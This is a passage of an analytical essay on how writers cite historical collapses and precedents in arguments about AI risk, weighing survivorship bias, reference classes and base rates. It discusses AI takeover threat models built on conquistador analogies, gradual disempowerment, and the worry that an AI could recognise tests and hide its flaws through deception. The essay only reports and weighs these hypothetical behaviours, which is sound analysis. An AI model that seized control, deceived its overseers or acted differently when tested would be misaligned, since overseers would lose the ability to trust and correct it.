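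Diamond himself reviewed the book in *Nature* in February 2010. He called its positive message about human behaviour laudable but thought it led the authors to distort history. He objected to calling a society resilient when everyone in it ends up dead, or when it "loses writing, state government and great art for centuries". Even if people later rebuild, he wrote, the first decline is serious enough to be called a collapse. He also complained that the authors offered no explanation of their own.

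Diamond's review caused a row because he did not tell readers that the book attacked his own work. iMediaEthics' *Jared Diamond reviews book about himself in Nature (Journal)* called this an undisclosed conflict of interest, although a note at the end of the review identified him as the author of *Collapse*. The omission was bad practice, but it doesn't affect whether his arguments are right.

In their reply, McAnany and colleagues disputed Diamond's facts about Greenland, Peru, Rwanda and Chaco Canyon in New Mexico. They said the whole point of their book was that many people survive a "collapse", and accused him of confusing deep social change with extinction. They seem to have the better case on most of these details. Savage Minds agreed, and answered Diamond's complaint about missing explanations by saying that the book did offer one, colonialism. That explains Easter Island and the Inca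 well, but not why the southern Maya cities emptied in the ninth century or why Norse farms stood deserted in the fifteenth.

The critics also have a moral, which is that readers should see indigenous peoples as survivors, not as relics of failed societies. This is a decent aim, and for the Maya it corrects a falsehood, but it affects which evidence gets attention. *Questioning Collapse* includes short features on living descendants of supposedly collapsed societies. A people that died out can't supply one, so a reader who takes the features as a guide to how collapses usually end will be misled by survivorship bias. The Late Dorset, for example, have no descendants in modern Greenland, according to the genetic study that found no Norse ancestry there.

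Some revisionists go beyond correcting individual cases. At a meeting in Cambridge that Lawler reported on, scholars argued that true social collapse is rare. This is a claim about a base rate, and a few well-studied cases can't support it any better than Diamond's can support the opposite claim. It also depends on what counts as "true" collapse. The fall of the Western Roman Empire doesn't count if almost nobody can be left to carry on, however many people lost their livelihoods. If the loss of a government is enough, collapses are common, and some probably benefited the people who had been paying taxes to it.

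"Resilience" can be defined just as loosely. If it covers farmers who stay and irrigate, families who flee, and descendants who rebuild 300 years later, then almost any society with survivors was resilient. Anyone who uses the word should say what people kept and what they gave up to keep it. At Chichén Itzá, for example, that account would have to include the people who paid the tribute.

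## How do arguments about AI use historical cases?

Some writers who warn about AI mention Easter Island or the fall of Rome, but they also cite conquests, mutinies, frauds and industrial accidents. Writers can choose these cases for their outcomes as easily as they can choose collapses, so here too it matters how the writer found the case and whether it shows that something can happen, how it happens, or how often.

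### Small forces that won

Some people worry that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could seize control of the world even if it started with few resources. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares this with the careers of three early sixteenth-century commanders. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with small Spanish forces, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

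Kokotajlo's commanders all succeeded, which is fine for showing that such success is possible. He says he is not a historian and is unsure how the conquistadors managed it, and he thinks the cases are suggestive but do not "prove anything about AI".

It is less clear what the cases show. By one estimate, native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Smallpox had also killed so many Aztecs that their army's chain of command had broken down by the time Cortés returned to their capital. So the conquest of Mexico shows that a small group can bring down an empire with the help of an epidemic and many local allies. That is still relevant, since an AI might recruit people too, but it is less surprising than a few hundred men defeating millions.

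The three victories also can't show how often small forces win. The Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya, who had no single emperor to capture, and the Portuguese gained very little in China or Japan at the time.

### A catalogue of thirteen dangers

Cortés and Pizarro appear again in a much longer collection, published in January 2026. It describes thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with precedents from history, business and biology that caused serious harm. It gives ten examples of a powerful helper turning on its employer, from the Praetorian Guard, who murdered emperors and once auctioned the throne, to Microsoft, which licensed an operating system to IBM and ended up controlling the market. It uses the late Ottoman Empire to illustrate the danger that people can't bring themselves to switch off a bad system. Nearly everyone thought the empire was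 failing, but rival powers kept refinancing it because they feared the war that might follow its collapse.

The writer, who had extensive help from an AI, argues that the dangers of superintelligence are easy to dismiss as fantasy because nobody has built one. The catalogue of precedents is meant to show that these worries follow patterns we already know. The writer doesn't expect any case to repeat itself exactly, so most entries illustrate a mechanism, and some also serve as existence proofs.

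The design can't show how often any of these patterns causes harm. The catalogue includes a hired force only if it betrayed or failed its employer. The writer could have found ten examples whether half of all hired forces had done so or only one in 200. To estimate the rate, we would also need to count the forces that stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506.

In one respect the catalogue is less informative than the invented historian's 100 collapsed societies, which at least showed what share had cleared their forests. The catalogue includes only cases with both the dangerous feature and a bad ending, so it can't show what share of disasters had the feature. Adding more entries wouldn't help. Someone using an AI to search could probably compile an equally long list of loyal mercenaries in an afternoon.

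Most of this doesn't count against the catalogue's stated purpose, but some of its wording goes further than that purpose. One example is the claim that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that their most urgent task is to grab power. The cases given are the Bolsheviks, the Jacobins and others who took power. Movements that never tried to take power, or tried and failed, mostly don't go down in history as revolutions.

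Many of the cases also ended in recovery. The Janissaries, an Ottoman corps of slave soldiers, killed a reforming sultan and blocked military reform for generations. But Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, and the empire lasted almost another century. Napoleon reorganised much of Europe before a coalition removed him. The catalogue is meant to warn of a permanent loss of control, but these cases aren't evidence that the loss would be permanent. That part of the warning depends on the claim that a superintelligence would be too capable for anyone to dislodge, which has to be argued separately.

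The entries vary a lot in how well they illustrate mechanisms. One of the best is Knight Capital, a trading firm that switched on faulty software in 2012 and lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what to turn off. The event is recent and well documented, and AI systems share the feature that mattered, which was that the software acted faster than people could diagnose it.

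Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that passing a test means little if the thing being tested can tell that it is a test. The company's engine software could recognise an official test and ran cleanly only while the test lasted. But engineers wrote that behaviour into the software on purpose. The worry about AI is that training could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it, and the fraud is no evidence that it would.

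### Easter Island in an AI guide

The catalogue also briefly mentions Easter Island. It calls the island's history a "canonical story" and uses it to show that people making sensible individual decisions can ruin the land they all depend on. That use is fairly safe, although the example is less pure because rats also contributed to the damage.

*The Easter Island Collapse*, an entry in the online AI reference work You On AI Field Guide, goes much further and presents the old story as fact. According to the entry, the islanders cut down every tree, the forest was gone by about 1650, and the population then seems to have fallen by 70 to 90 per cent within a century. The islanders' genomes do not fit a fall of that size. The entry's one paragraph on the dispute covers Hunt and Lipo's objections but omits the genetic evidence and ends with Diamond's view. The entry also credits Bahn and Flenley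 with showing that deforestation came before a population collapse, although they have conceded that they did not prove an ecological disaster.

The guide uses Easter Island to illustrate a mechanism. Each person fells a tree for a good reason, nobody can see when felling outpaces regrowth, and everything that depends on timber then fails in turn. Someone worried about competition between AI companies could find the first two steps useful even if no Easter Islander ever starved. Only the last step makes the story a warning about the end of a civilisation, and the evidence for that step is the weakest.

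### A case that went well

In *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire*, the economist Gupta (2026) worries that people may find AI that does what they want so useful that they hand over their reasoning, then their decisions, and eventually their ability to act for themselves. To see how delegation can turn out, he looks at three kinds of work that the Romans gave to others: intellectual, political and military. He chose the cases by the kind of task, and he judges that delegating intellectual work went well.

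Greeks did most of the intellectual work. Greek tutors, many of them enslaved, brought up the children of the Roman elite, and most physicians seem to have been Greek. Many secretaries, accountants and architects were Greek too. Traditionalists such as Cato the Elder preferred Roman remedies, but the army needed medicine that worked, and in 46 BC Julius Caesar offered Greek physicians citizenship.

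Gupta thinks this "worked quite well for the Romans", largely because law, the army, the magistracies and the Senate stayed in Roman hands. Romans could also get rid of Greeks who became too powerful. Narcissus and Pallas, two former slaves, gained huge fortunes and influence as administrators under the emperor Claudius, and both died on the orders of those in power. Later emperors gave such posts to Romans of the equestrian class, who had careers and reputations to protect.

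Including a success makes the comparison much more informative. The Greek case shows that a society can hand over a great deal of its thinking and keep control for centuries, whereas a reader who saw only failures might conclude that delegation itself is the danger. The danger may instead be something narrower, such as handing over the final decisions or losing the power to dismiss whoever does the work. This narrower possibility is also easier to check today, because we can ask which decisions people are keeping for themselves as they adopt AI.

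Rome's success alone can't show that the Romans kept control because they held the army and the Senate. To test that, we would need societies that delegated their intellectual work and also lost their military and political posts, and others that kept those posts but still lost control. The Romans could also execute Greeks who caused trouble, which may have mattered more than who sat in the Senate.

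Some of the evidence is also less direct than it looks. Geneticists studied the DNA of 48 people from imperial Rome and found that only two belonged to the genetic group typical of the area's earlier inhabitants. This shows that a great many newcomers arrived, mostly with ancestry from further south and east, but we can't infer from ancestry who kept the accounts.

The verdict also depends on how late a date we judge from. The Latin West eventually forgot Greek, and even Augustine was not fluent in it. After the West lost contact with the Greek East, it lacked the main works of medicine, astronomy and philosophy until it recovered them centuries later through Byzantium and Arabic translations. Gupta concludes that delegation is fine as long as you can still understand the work and redo it yourself. That seems sensible, though the break-up of the empire caused much of this damage, which might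 have been less severe if the two halves had stayed in touch. Others have judged the Greek influence far more harshly. The University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire* lists all the causes of Rome's fall that Demandt collected, including "Hellenization".

### An argument that hardly needs precedents

Gupta's title refers to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which uses history quite differently. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues mainly from a mechanism. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and would suffer if they neglected them.

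Suppose that AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. If it makes payments to support citizens who have lost their jobs, it also gains power over them. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes these changes harder to reverse. All of this can happen without any AI plotting against anyone, because people and institutions are only following their incentives.

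The paper's historical cases are brief, and none is a collapsed society. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments that had to invest in education moved towards democracy within two generations. The tobacco industry shows how a business can use its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are producing more elaborate art than ever, yet have little influence in the countries around them. Human culture might fare similarly beside a much larger machine culture. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, adds the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

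Kulveit and colleagues seem to have chosen these cases because they fit, and the argument would be just as strong without most of them. The decline of the aristocrats, for instance, shows that a dominant group can lose its position without being conquered, but not that this usually happens. Some landed families profited greatly from coal and city rents. The aristocrats' power also passed to other people, which most of us do not regard as a catastrophe.

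No precedent could settle the paper's main claim, which is that people are protected by being needed and that AI would remove this protection. The paper says of the protection that "we have never seen its absence", so the claim has to rest on reasoning alone.

The claim that governments treat citizens well because they need them is a claim about history. If it is true, governments that need their citizens less should treat them worse. The paper's most important case is therefore the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on taxing its people. Such states are often less responsive to their citizens, but a few examples chosen for being unresponsive would prove little. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy. It was also a democracy before it found the oil, so established institutions may survive when the need for people declines. A proper test would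 compare all the oil states with similar states that have no oil.

Other cases show that being needed is not enough to protect people. Caribbean plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, yet worked huge numbers of them to death. Being needed may still help those who can refuse to work or threaten to revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues mention collapse in general terms once, when they argue that although past societies did appalling things, they still relied on people and would eventually collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. Most warnings treat collapse as the disaster, but this one treats it as a safeguard that they fear AI would remove. A state run by machines could carry on while its people starved. The paper offers no historical cases of this safeguard, although historians could test it. Skeletal evidence from the Hohokam suggests that "eventually" may be a long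 time, since their settlements lasted through generations of poor health.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Jedlička criticised the paper for leaving out resistance. He argues that the paper's feedback loops only make things worse, whereas historically people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. He cites the military historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička describes his own historical analogies as mainly heuristic, so he too uses cases to suggest possibilities rather than to measure how often they occur.

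The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and explain how AI could weaken each of them. They could also answer that past protesters had leverage because employers and armies needed them. A long record of successful resistance would then be weak evidence about a world where employers and armies no longer need people. But Jedlička has a good reply. People may react to what they expect, so if they see the change coming, they can resist while they are still needed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, and the English aristocracy and the history of warfare provide little evidence about that.

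### The fears that came to nothing

Optimists about AI also cite historical cases. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto likening the fear of AI to a "moral panic". Andreessen argues that every important new technology, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, has set off such a panic. As evidence, he cites the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about new inventions.

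The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a public debate in 2023, citing past fears of new technology. He said Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, and the Catholic Church thought printing would make it lose control of doctrine. He also said people had claimed that passengers could not breathe on a train going at 50 kilometres an hour.

One argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies and are therefore probably overestimating the risks of AI. Its premise is about frequency, so the list of past fears has to show how often people overestimate such risks, which is the hardest thing to establish from historical cases.

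A critic of both men objected that such a list can include only technologies that turned out to be safe. A warning that airships were too dangerous for mass transport, or that a certain pesticide would make people ill, was right, so nobody quotes it as a silly panic. The list therefore suffers from survivorship bias. The Pessimists Archive probably has the same problem, since an article in Daily Maverick calls its cuttings "amusing in hindsight", and a warning that came true would seldom be amusing.

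The critic concludes that the argument is circular, because it works only if AI belongs with the safe technologies. That is a bit strong, since people might overestimate most risks. Somebody could test this by collecting warnings before checking what happened next, but Andreessen and LeCun cite no such collection.

One of the fears that LeCun cites as false alarms was arguably justified. The Church feared that it would lose control of doctrine, and it did lose control across much of Europe after printers spread the Protestant reformers' writings. The fear seems silly now because few people share the Church's regret. LeCun also mentioned that the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press, which by one historian's account hastened its decline. Writers can therefore use the same empire to warn against rejecting a new technology and, as in the catalogue of thirteen dangers, against becoming dependent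 on a bad one.

Andreessen's version is more careful than the three-step argument. In a passage that appears in the repost *a16z* (2023), he concedes that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes", and that often the same technologies did enormous good. Cars, for example, are on his list of panics, while leaded petrol, which damaged children's brains, is in the catalogue of disasters. Both entries are fair, so even with a complete list of technologies, we would have to decide what counts as safe before we could calculate a base rate.

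A commenter defended the optimists by pointing out that few of these technologies were safe to begin with. Engines in all sorts of vehicles caught fire many times, and engineers kept changing the designs and adding firewalls and fire-suppression systems until such fires became uncommon. There are far more wrong ways than right ways to build most things, and people found the right ones by trial and error. On this view, people could do the same with AI if they can try many designs and clean up after the ones that fail.

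This argument is better than the original because it gives a reason why AI might turn out like the technologies on the list. It also changes how we should judge the old warnings. Anyone who said that early engines were a fire hazard was right, and may have helped get the firewalls built. Calling that warning a false alarm because modern engines rarely burn would repeat the mistake of dismissing warnings that people acted on.

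The critic replied that we can't just assume AI belongs with the technologies that people managed to improve. We could just as easily group it with airships and conclude that it will stay dangerous. The general point is fair, though airships are a debatable example, since builders could use helium instead of hydrogen and aeroplanes would probably have displaced them anyway.

Trial and error works when people notice a failure soon enough and survive it. An engine fire is easy to notice and usually destroys one vehicle. Leaded petrol caused harm that was slow and hard to see, and companies kept selling it for decades. The commenter accepts that AI could be more like leaded petrol if a system hid its flaws until late, and names deception as the main reason to worry. How many attempts we get with AI will depend on how early its failures show and how much harm they do, and we can't learn either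 from a list of trains and radios.

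## Do these biases defeat AI risk arguments that cite collapses?

A biased choice of cases doesn't defeat every AI risk argument that cites a collapse. The bias hardly matters if the writer only wants to show that something can happen, and it does limited harm if the case illustrates a mechanism supported by other evidence. But hand-picked collapses can't show that a disaster is likely.

### One true case

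Rome is a safe example to cite as proof that societies can collapse. Easter Island is riskier, because the islanders' genomes are evidence against the population crash in the popular story. The island still proves that people, with the help of rats, can destroy a forest they use.

The Janissaries are a counterexample to the optimistic claim that a state can dismiss a dangerous servant whenever it likes, but a single counterexample does not refute the view of the many people who think only that an AI disaster is unlikely.

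Writers on AI also use existence proofs about experts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of tapping nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that they usually are. Physicists are right, for instance, that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

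### Would the argument survive without the case?

A simple way to test a mechanism is to remove the historical case and see what support remains. *Gradual Disempowerment* does well because its argument is mostly about incentives. The Easter Island entry in the online AI guide does worse because, without the island, nothing supports its last step, in which a whole society collapses.

Research on climate change offers a better model. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) distinguish three ways warming could bring societies down. Drought, heat and flooding could ruin farming and water supplies directly. Food shortages could lead to export bans or wars that spread the damage. Warming could also leave the world too weak to cope with another shock, such as a pandemic. They want researchers to study these mechanisms together with cases of successful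 adaptation. For example, when land sank and the sea rose around coastal cities, people often built sea defences rather than leave.

Writers on AI could do the same, as Gupta did by including the Greek tutors and physicians whom the Romans relied on without losing control.

### What a long list adds

The catalogue of thirteen dangers and the optimists' lists of silly panics both contain many cases. Whether that is evidence of anything depends on how many cases the writer searched.

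Suppose we don't know whether warnings about new technologies come true 50 per cent of the time or 5 per cent. If somebody picks one old warning at random and it came true, that is strong evidence for the higher rate, because it is ten times as likely at that rate. If somebody instead searches 100 warnings for one that came true, they will find one more than 99 per cent of the time even at the lower rate, so finding one is almost no evidence for either rate.

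Ten examples would be strong evidence if they came from only 100 warnings, because at the lower rate a search of that size would find that many only about 3 per cent of the time. But a search of 1,000 warnings would almost certainly find ten at either rate. Writers rarely say how many cases they looked at, so readers can't tell whether a list of examples is strong evidence or just the result of a long search.

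Optimists who list harmless panics face the same problem. Writers can use some arguments from history before anybody has counted the cases, but those who haven't counted shouldn't say what "usually" happens.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024, one critic argued that people who worry about AI choose their analogies for the picture they evoke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be cute when young but could tear your face off as an adult. The critic asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that an AI might turn on its makers, but it gives a reason to think this is likely only if AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

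The critic made a similar complaint about analogies to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as possible. Some writers conclude that an AI may likewise fail to adopt the goals its developers train it for. The critic objects that they could as easily have compared training to how a person learns during a lifetime. The critic accepts analogies as explanations, but wants anyone who uses them to estimate a risk to look for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest a different conclusion. Otherwise, the critic thinks, writers should argue directly about how AI systems work.

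The critic expected AI systems to share our concepts and fit into our society, and called this a straightforward extrapolation from current trends. A commenter replied that such extrapolation is also informal reasoning with a hidden analogy, so direct arguments rest on comparisons too. That seems fair, although being common doesn't make hidden analogies any more reliable.

Another commenter suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which fits better. This is more practical than giving up analogies, and it leads to better questions even if neither analogy settles the matter. For example, dogs make safer pets than chimpanzees largely because people have bred them for thousands of years to live with us, while a hand-reared chimpanzee is still a wild animal. So we can ask whether training an AI is more like breeding or hand-rearing. Developers can shape a model far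 more thoroughly than a breeder can shape a dog, but they can reward only the behaviour they can check.

The alternative has to be a fair comparison. Cotra's interviewer offered an alternative in which AI is a tool like Google Maps, but the critic replied that few serious optimists think of AI that way. Tikopia is a fair comparison for Easter Island because its people also lived on a small, remote island and depended on their trees.

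### Six reference classes

A more ambitious remedy is to collect whole classes of cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried this for AI with superhuman general intelligence, aiming to find a prior, or starting estimate, that other evidence should then raise or lower. Five of the classes gave estimates of the risk of extinction over 50 years.

| Reference class | What the estimate measures | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
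|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that AI kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Other proposed extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |

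The sixth class, governments and companies, served only to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might come to control. None of the classes consists of collapsed societies. Leaving them out is reasonable, because people usually survive the collapse of their society, and no society has collapsed because of a more intelligent rival.

The prior for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. Much of the difference comes from choices about what to count.

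The estimates for species show this most clearly. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case of a more intelligent species, the estimate is 50 per cent. But as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the other seven living species of great ape caused an extinction when it appeared. Averaging the same extinctions over all eight great apes lowers the estimate to about 6 per cent, and averaging them over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1 per cent.

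The estimates for inventions depend on a different choice. No invention has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for an event that has not happened in n attempts:

estimated chance = 1 ÷ (2n + 2)

Here n is the number of earlier inventions that might have seemed capable of causing extinction. The highest figure in the table corresponds to about 7 such inventions, and the lowest, 0.6 per cent, to about 81. The estimate changes tenfold depending on which inventions count as threatening, even though none of them caused extinction.

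The result depends even on the method of averaging. The ordinary weighted average across the classes is nearly 4 per cent, but a geometric average, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is about 0.03 per cent. Freitas-Groff also set the weights partly by intuition, giving the most weight to the species class.

Critics call this problem "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with the reference class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range, and we can see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who compares AI mainly to humans' effect on other animals will worry more than someone who compares it mainly to asteroids.

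The last point is the best of these because the exercise turns a vague disagreement about the danger into a specific one about whether AI is more like a new species or a new product. The spread is less informative, since it depends on which classes people happened to suggest and how many versions of each went into the spreadsheet. Freitas-Groff describes the work as a rough starting point.

The same exercise put AI's likely share of the resources people now control at 5 to 60 per cent, far above the estimates for extinction. People would not necessarily have lost control, since they might still decide how AI systems used those resources.

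The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, and the answer might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of data. Extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past, they argue, that the choice of data comes down to intuition. Forecasters who rely on judgement also disagree with one another. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median specialist forecaster at 0.38 per cent. Few changed their minds after months of trying to persuade one another.

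Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such numbers are too unreliable to justify a costly policy by themselves. But if no class of past events lets us estimate the risk, we also can't use the past to conclude that the risk is small.

### Do high stakes excuse weak evidence?

Someone who accepts all this might still say that it's too dangerous to wait for better precedents when everyone's life is at stake. Stakes do affect how much evidence we should demand before acting. If 8 billion people are at risk, a 0.03 per cent chance of extinction means 2.4 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of research and some expensive precautions.

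However, the 0.03 per cent figure needs a basis, and a list of collapses can't provide one. High stakes make a small risk more important, but not more likely. They are also not enough to determine which precaution to take, since a bad one could itself do serious harm.

Steel and colleagues use the argument more modestly. They say that nobody has a solid basis for dismissing a worldwide collapse caused by climate change, and conclude that scientists should study how one might happen. They also warn against a bias towards predicting doom. Their reasoning is sound, because the high stakes can justify investigating a danger before we know how likely it is.

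On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observes that people who study threats to human survival tend to worry more about the threats that are harder to analyse. Those threats may really be the most dangerous, but it may also be that a frightening first impression lasts longer when there is little evidence to correct it. If so, a vivid story about a doomed island would strengthen that impression, which is another reason for care when citing collapses.

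### Is AI too different to compare?

Another defence is that base rates don't matter because AI will be unlike anything before it. AgentMa argues in *But AI is Different* (2026) that much of the case for extreme risk depends on this premise. For example, if a sceptic says that states have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, a believer can reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. In AgentMa's view, a believer can dismiss any precedent this way by imagining a powerful enough system, so no observation could count against the premise.

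The defence is especially awkward for a writer who cites collapses. If AI is too different from past cases for the societies that survived to be relevant evidence, then Easter Island isn't relevant evidence either.

Anyone who argues that AI breaks with historical precedent needs to specify how it differs and why that matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* does this by arguing that states have looked after people partly because they needed them, and that AI could end this need. Critics can examine that claim, and it doesn't undermine other precedents. Knight Capital's losses, for instance, are still a fair warning about software that acts faster than people can respond.

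*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the narrower point that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. This is true, so we can't infer from slow adoption that AI is just another technology, but the point doesn't show how AI differs from earlier technologies.

AgentMa also claims that philosophical arguments predict the future badly. Its main example is Russian revolutionaries, who argued fiercely about questions that turned out to matter little for economic development. But this is a single example, chosen because it was a failure. By contrast, Szilard correctly worked out the nuclear chain reaction by reasoning, before anyone had seen one.

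AgentMa's stronger argument is that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so we should expect to do worse at predicting something unprecedented. A commenter on *But AI is Different*, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent called Luci and admits to having a stake in the matter, correctly replies that if we can't be sure AI is different, we also can't be sure it is relevantly the same. Luci then concludes that wide uncertainty favours caution, but this repeats the argument from high stakes and also requires some idea of the odds.

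Vivek S, another commenter, thinks past technologies are a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI will eventually do all mental work. Electricity and television didn't, but nobody had a reason to think they could. This position seems the most sensible because it lets us use a precedent for one question and reject it for another.

### The disaster that nobody could record

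The last defence is that selection bias can also hide the risk of extinction. Nobody could have observed a base rate for human extinction above zero, because no one would be left to record it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) accordingly argues that people tend to underestimate catastrophic risks when they infer them from the past of a planet where life survived. The same problem affects a sceptical argument repeated in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, that estimates of the risk from technology ought to start from zero because the base rate for human extinction is zero.

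*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that survivorship bias does not distort our estimates of catastrophic risk, even though we can only observe histories that left survivors. Suppose that each generation faces a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of ending all life. Survivors would typically find traces of an eruption in only about one generation in 11, because histories with more eruptions seldom leave survivors. The true chance is 5.5 times that observed frequency, which may seem to imply that survivors should always adjust their estimates upwards.

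Thomas replies that survival is evidence too, because a long history without a fatal eruption is unlikely if eruptions are common. Suppose a people know of 11 past generations and find traces of one eruption. That history is about 72 times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each generation is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in 2. So the observed frequency is still the best guide.

Thomas also gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and so learns nothing about the diet from their long lives. If the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is real evidence too, but accepts that one step in the argument, about how to reason from one's own existence, will remain controversial.

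If so, our past is reassuring about old dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long. The paper also models several forms of survivorship bias and finds that they make little difference, unless intelligent observers always take a long and nearly fixed time to appear.

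But they say this gives no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced. Advanced AI is one of those dangers, and people have lived with it for only a very short time. If a new technology had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, people would still have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years. Our long history therefore can't show that AI is safe, because almost all of it took place without AI.

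None of this excuses a biased list of collapses. Nobody can record the extinction of humanity, but people do record the fall of neighbouring states, and archaeologists can study societies that survived, so a writer can't blame the limits of the evidence for leaving out the survivors.

### Rewriting the last tree

We can use five rules for citing past cases to find and fix the errors in an argument like "Easter Islanders felled their last tree without noticing, so we will not notice losing control to AI."

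1. Say what the case is for. "We will not notice" is a prediction, and one island can't support it. The most it can do is illustrate how a gradual loss might escape attention.

2. Decide how to choose cases before looking at how they ended. The writer probably chose Easter Island because it is a famous disaster. A better rule would be to take all the Pacific islands with good evidence about their forests. For AI, it would be better still to take societies that handed important work to outsiders, whether or not they regretted it.

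3. Add a comparison case. The people of Tikopia learned to manage their trees, so islanders do not always overlook a slow loss.

4. Check what specialists think now. Rats probably helped to destroy the forest, and nobody knows who felled the last palm or what they thought about it. The islanders must have noticed that wood was scarce, since they largely switched to burning grass. "Without noticing" is therefore the weakest part of the sentence.

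5. Separate what people knew then from what we know now. An islander could see that there were few palms left, but not that the forest would never return. "Losing control to AI" may also be a description that people can apply with confidence only afterwards. What they can check at the time is which decisions they have handed over, and whether they could take them back.

A version that follows these rules might read:

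On Easter Island, people and the rats they brought destroyed the palm forest over many generations, and nobody lived long enough to see the whole change. People on Tikopia learned to manage their trees and kept their island productive. We could also lose control of AI gradually, through many small decisions, so we should keep track of what we have handed over and whether we can still take it back.

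This version is longer and less frightening than the original, but a writer could defend it to an archaeologist. The claim about AI is now only that something could happen. The writer has to support it with evidence about companies, governments and AI systems, and with that evidence could leave out both islands.
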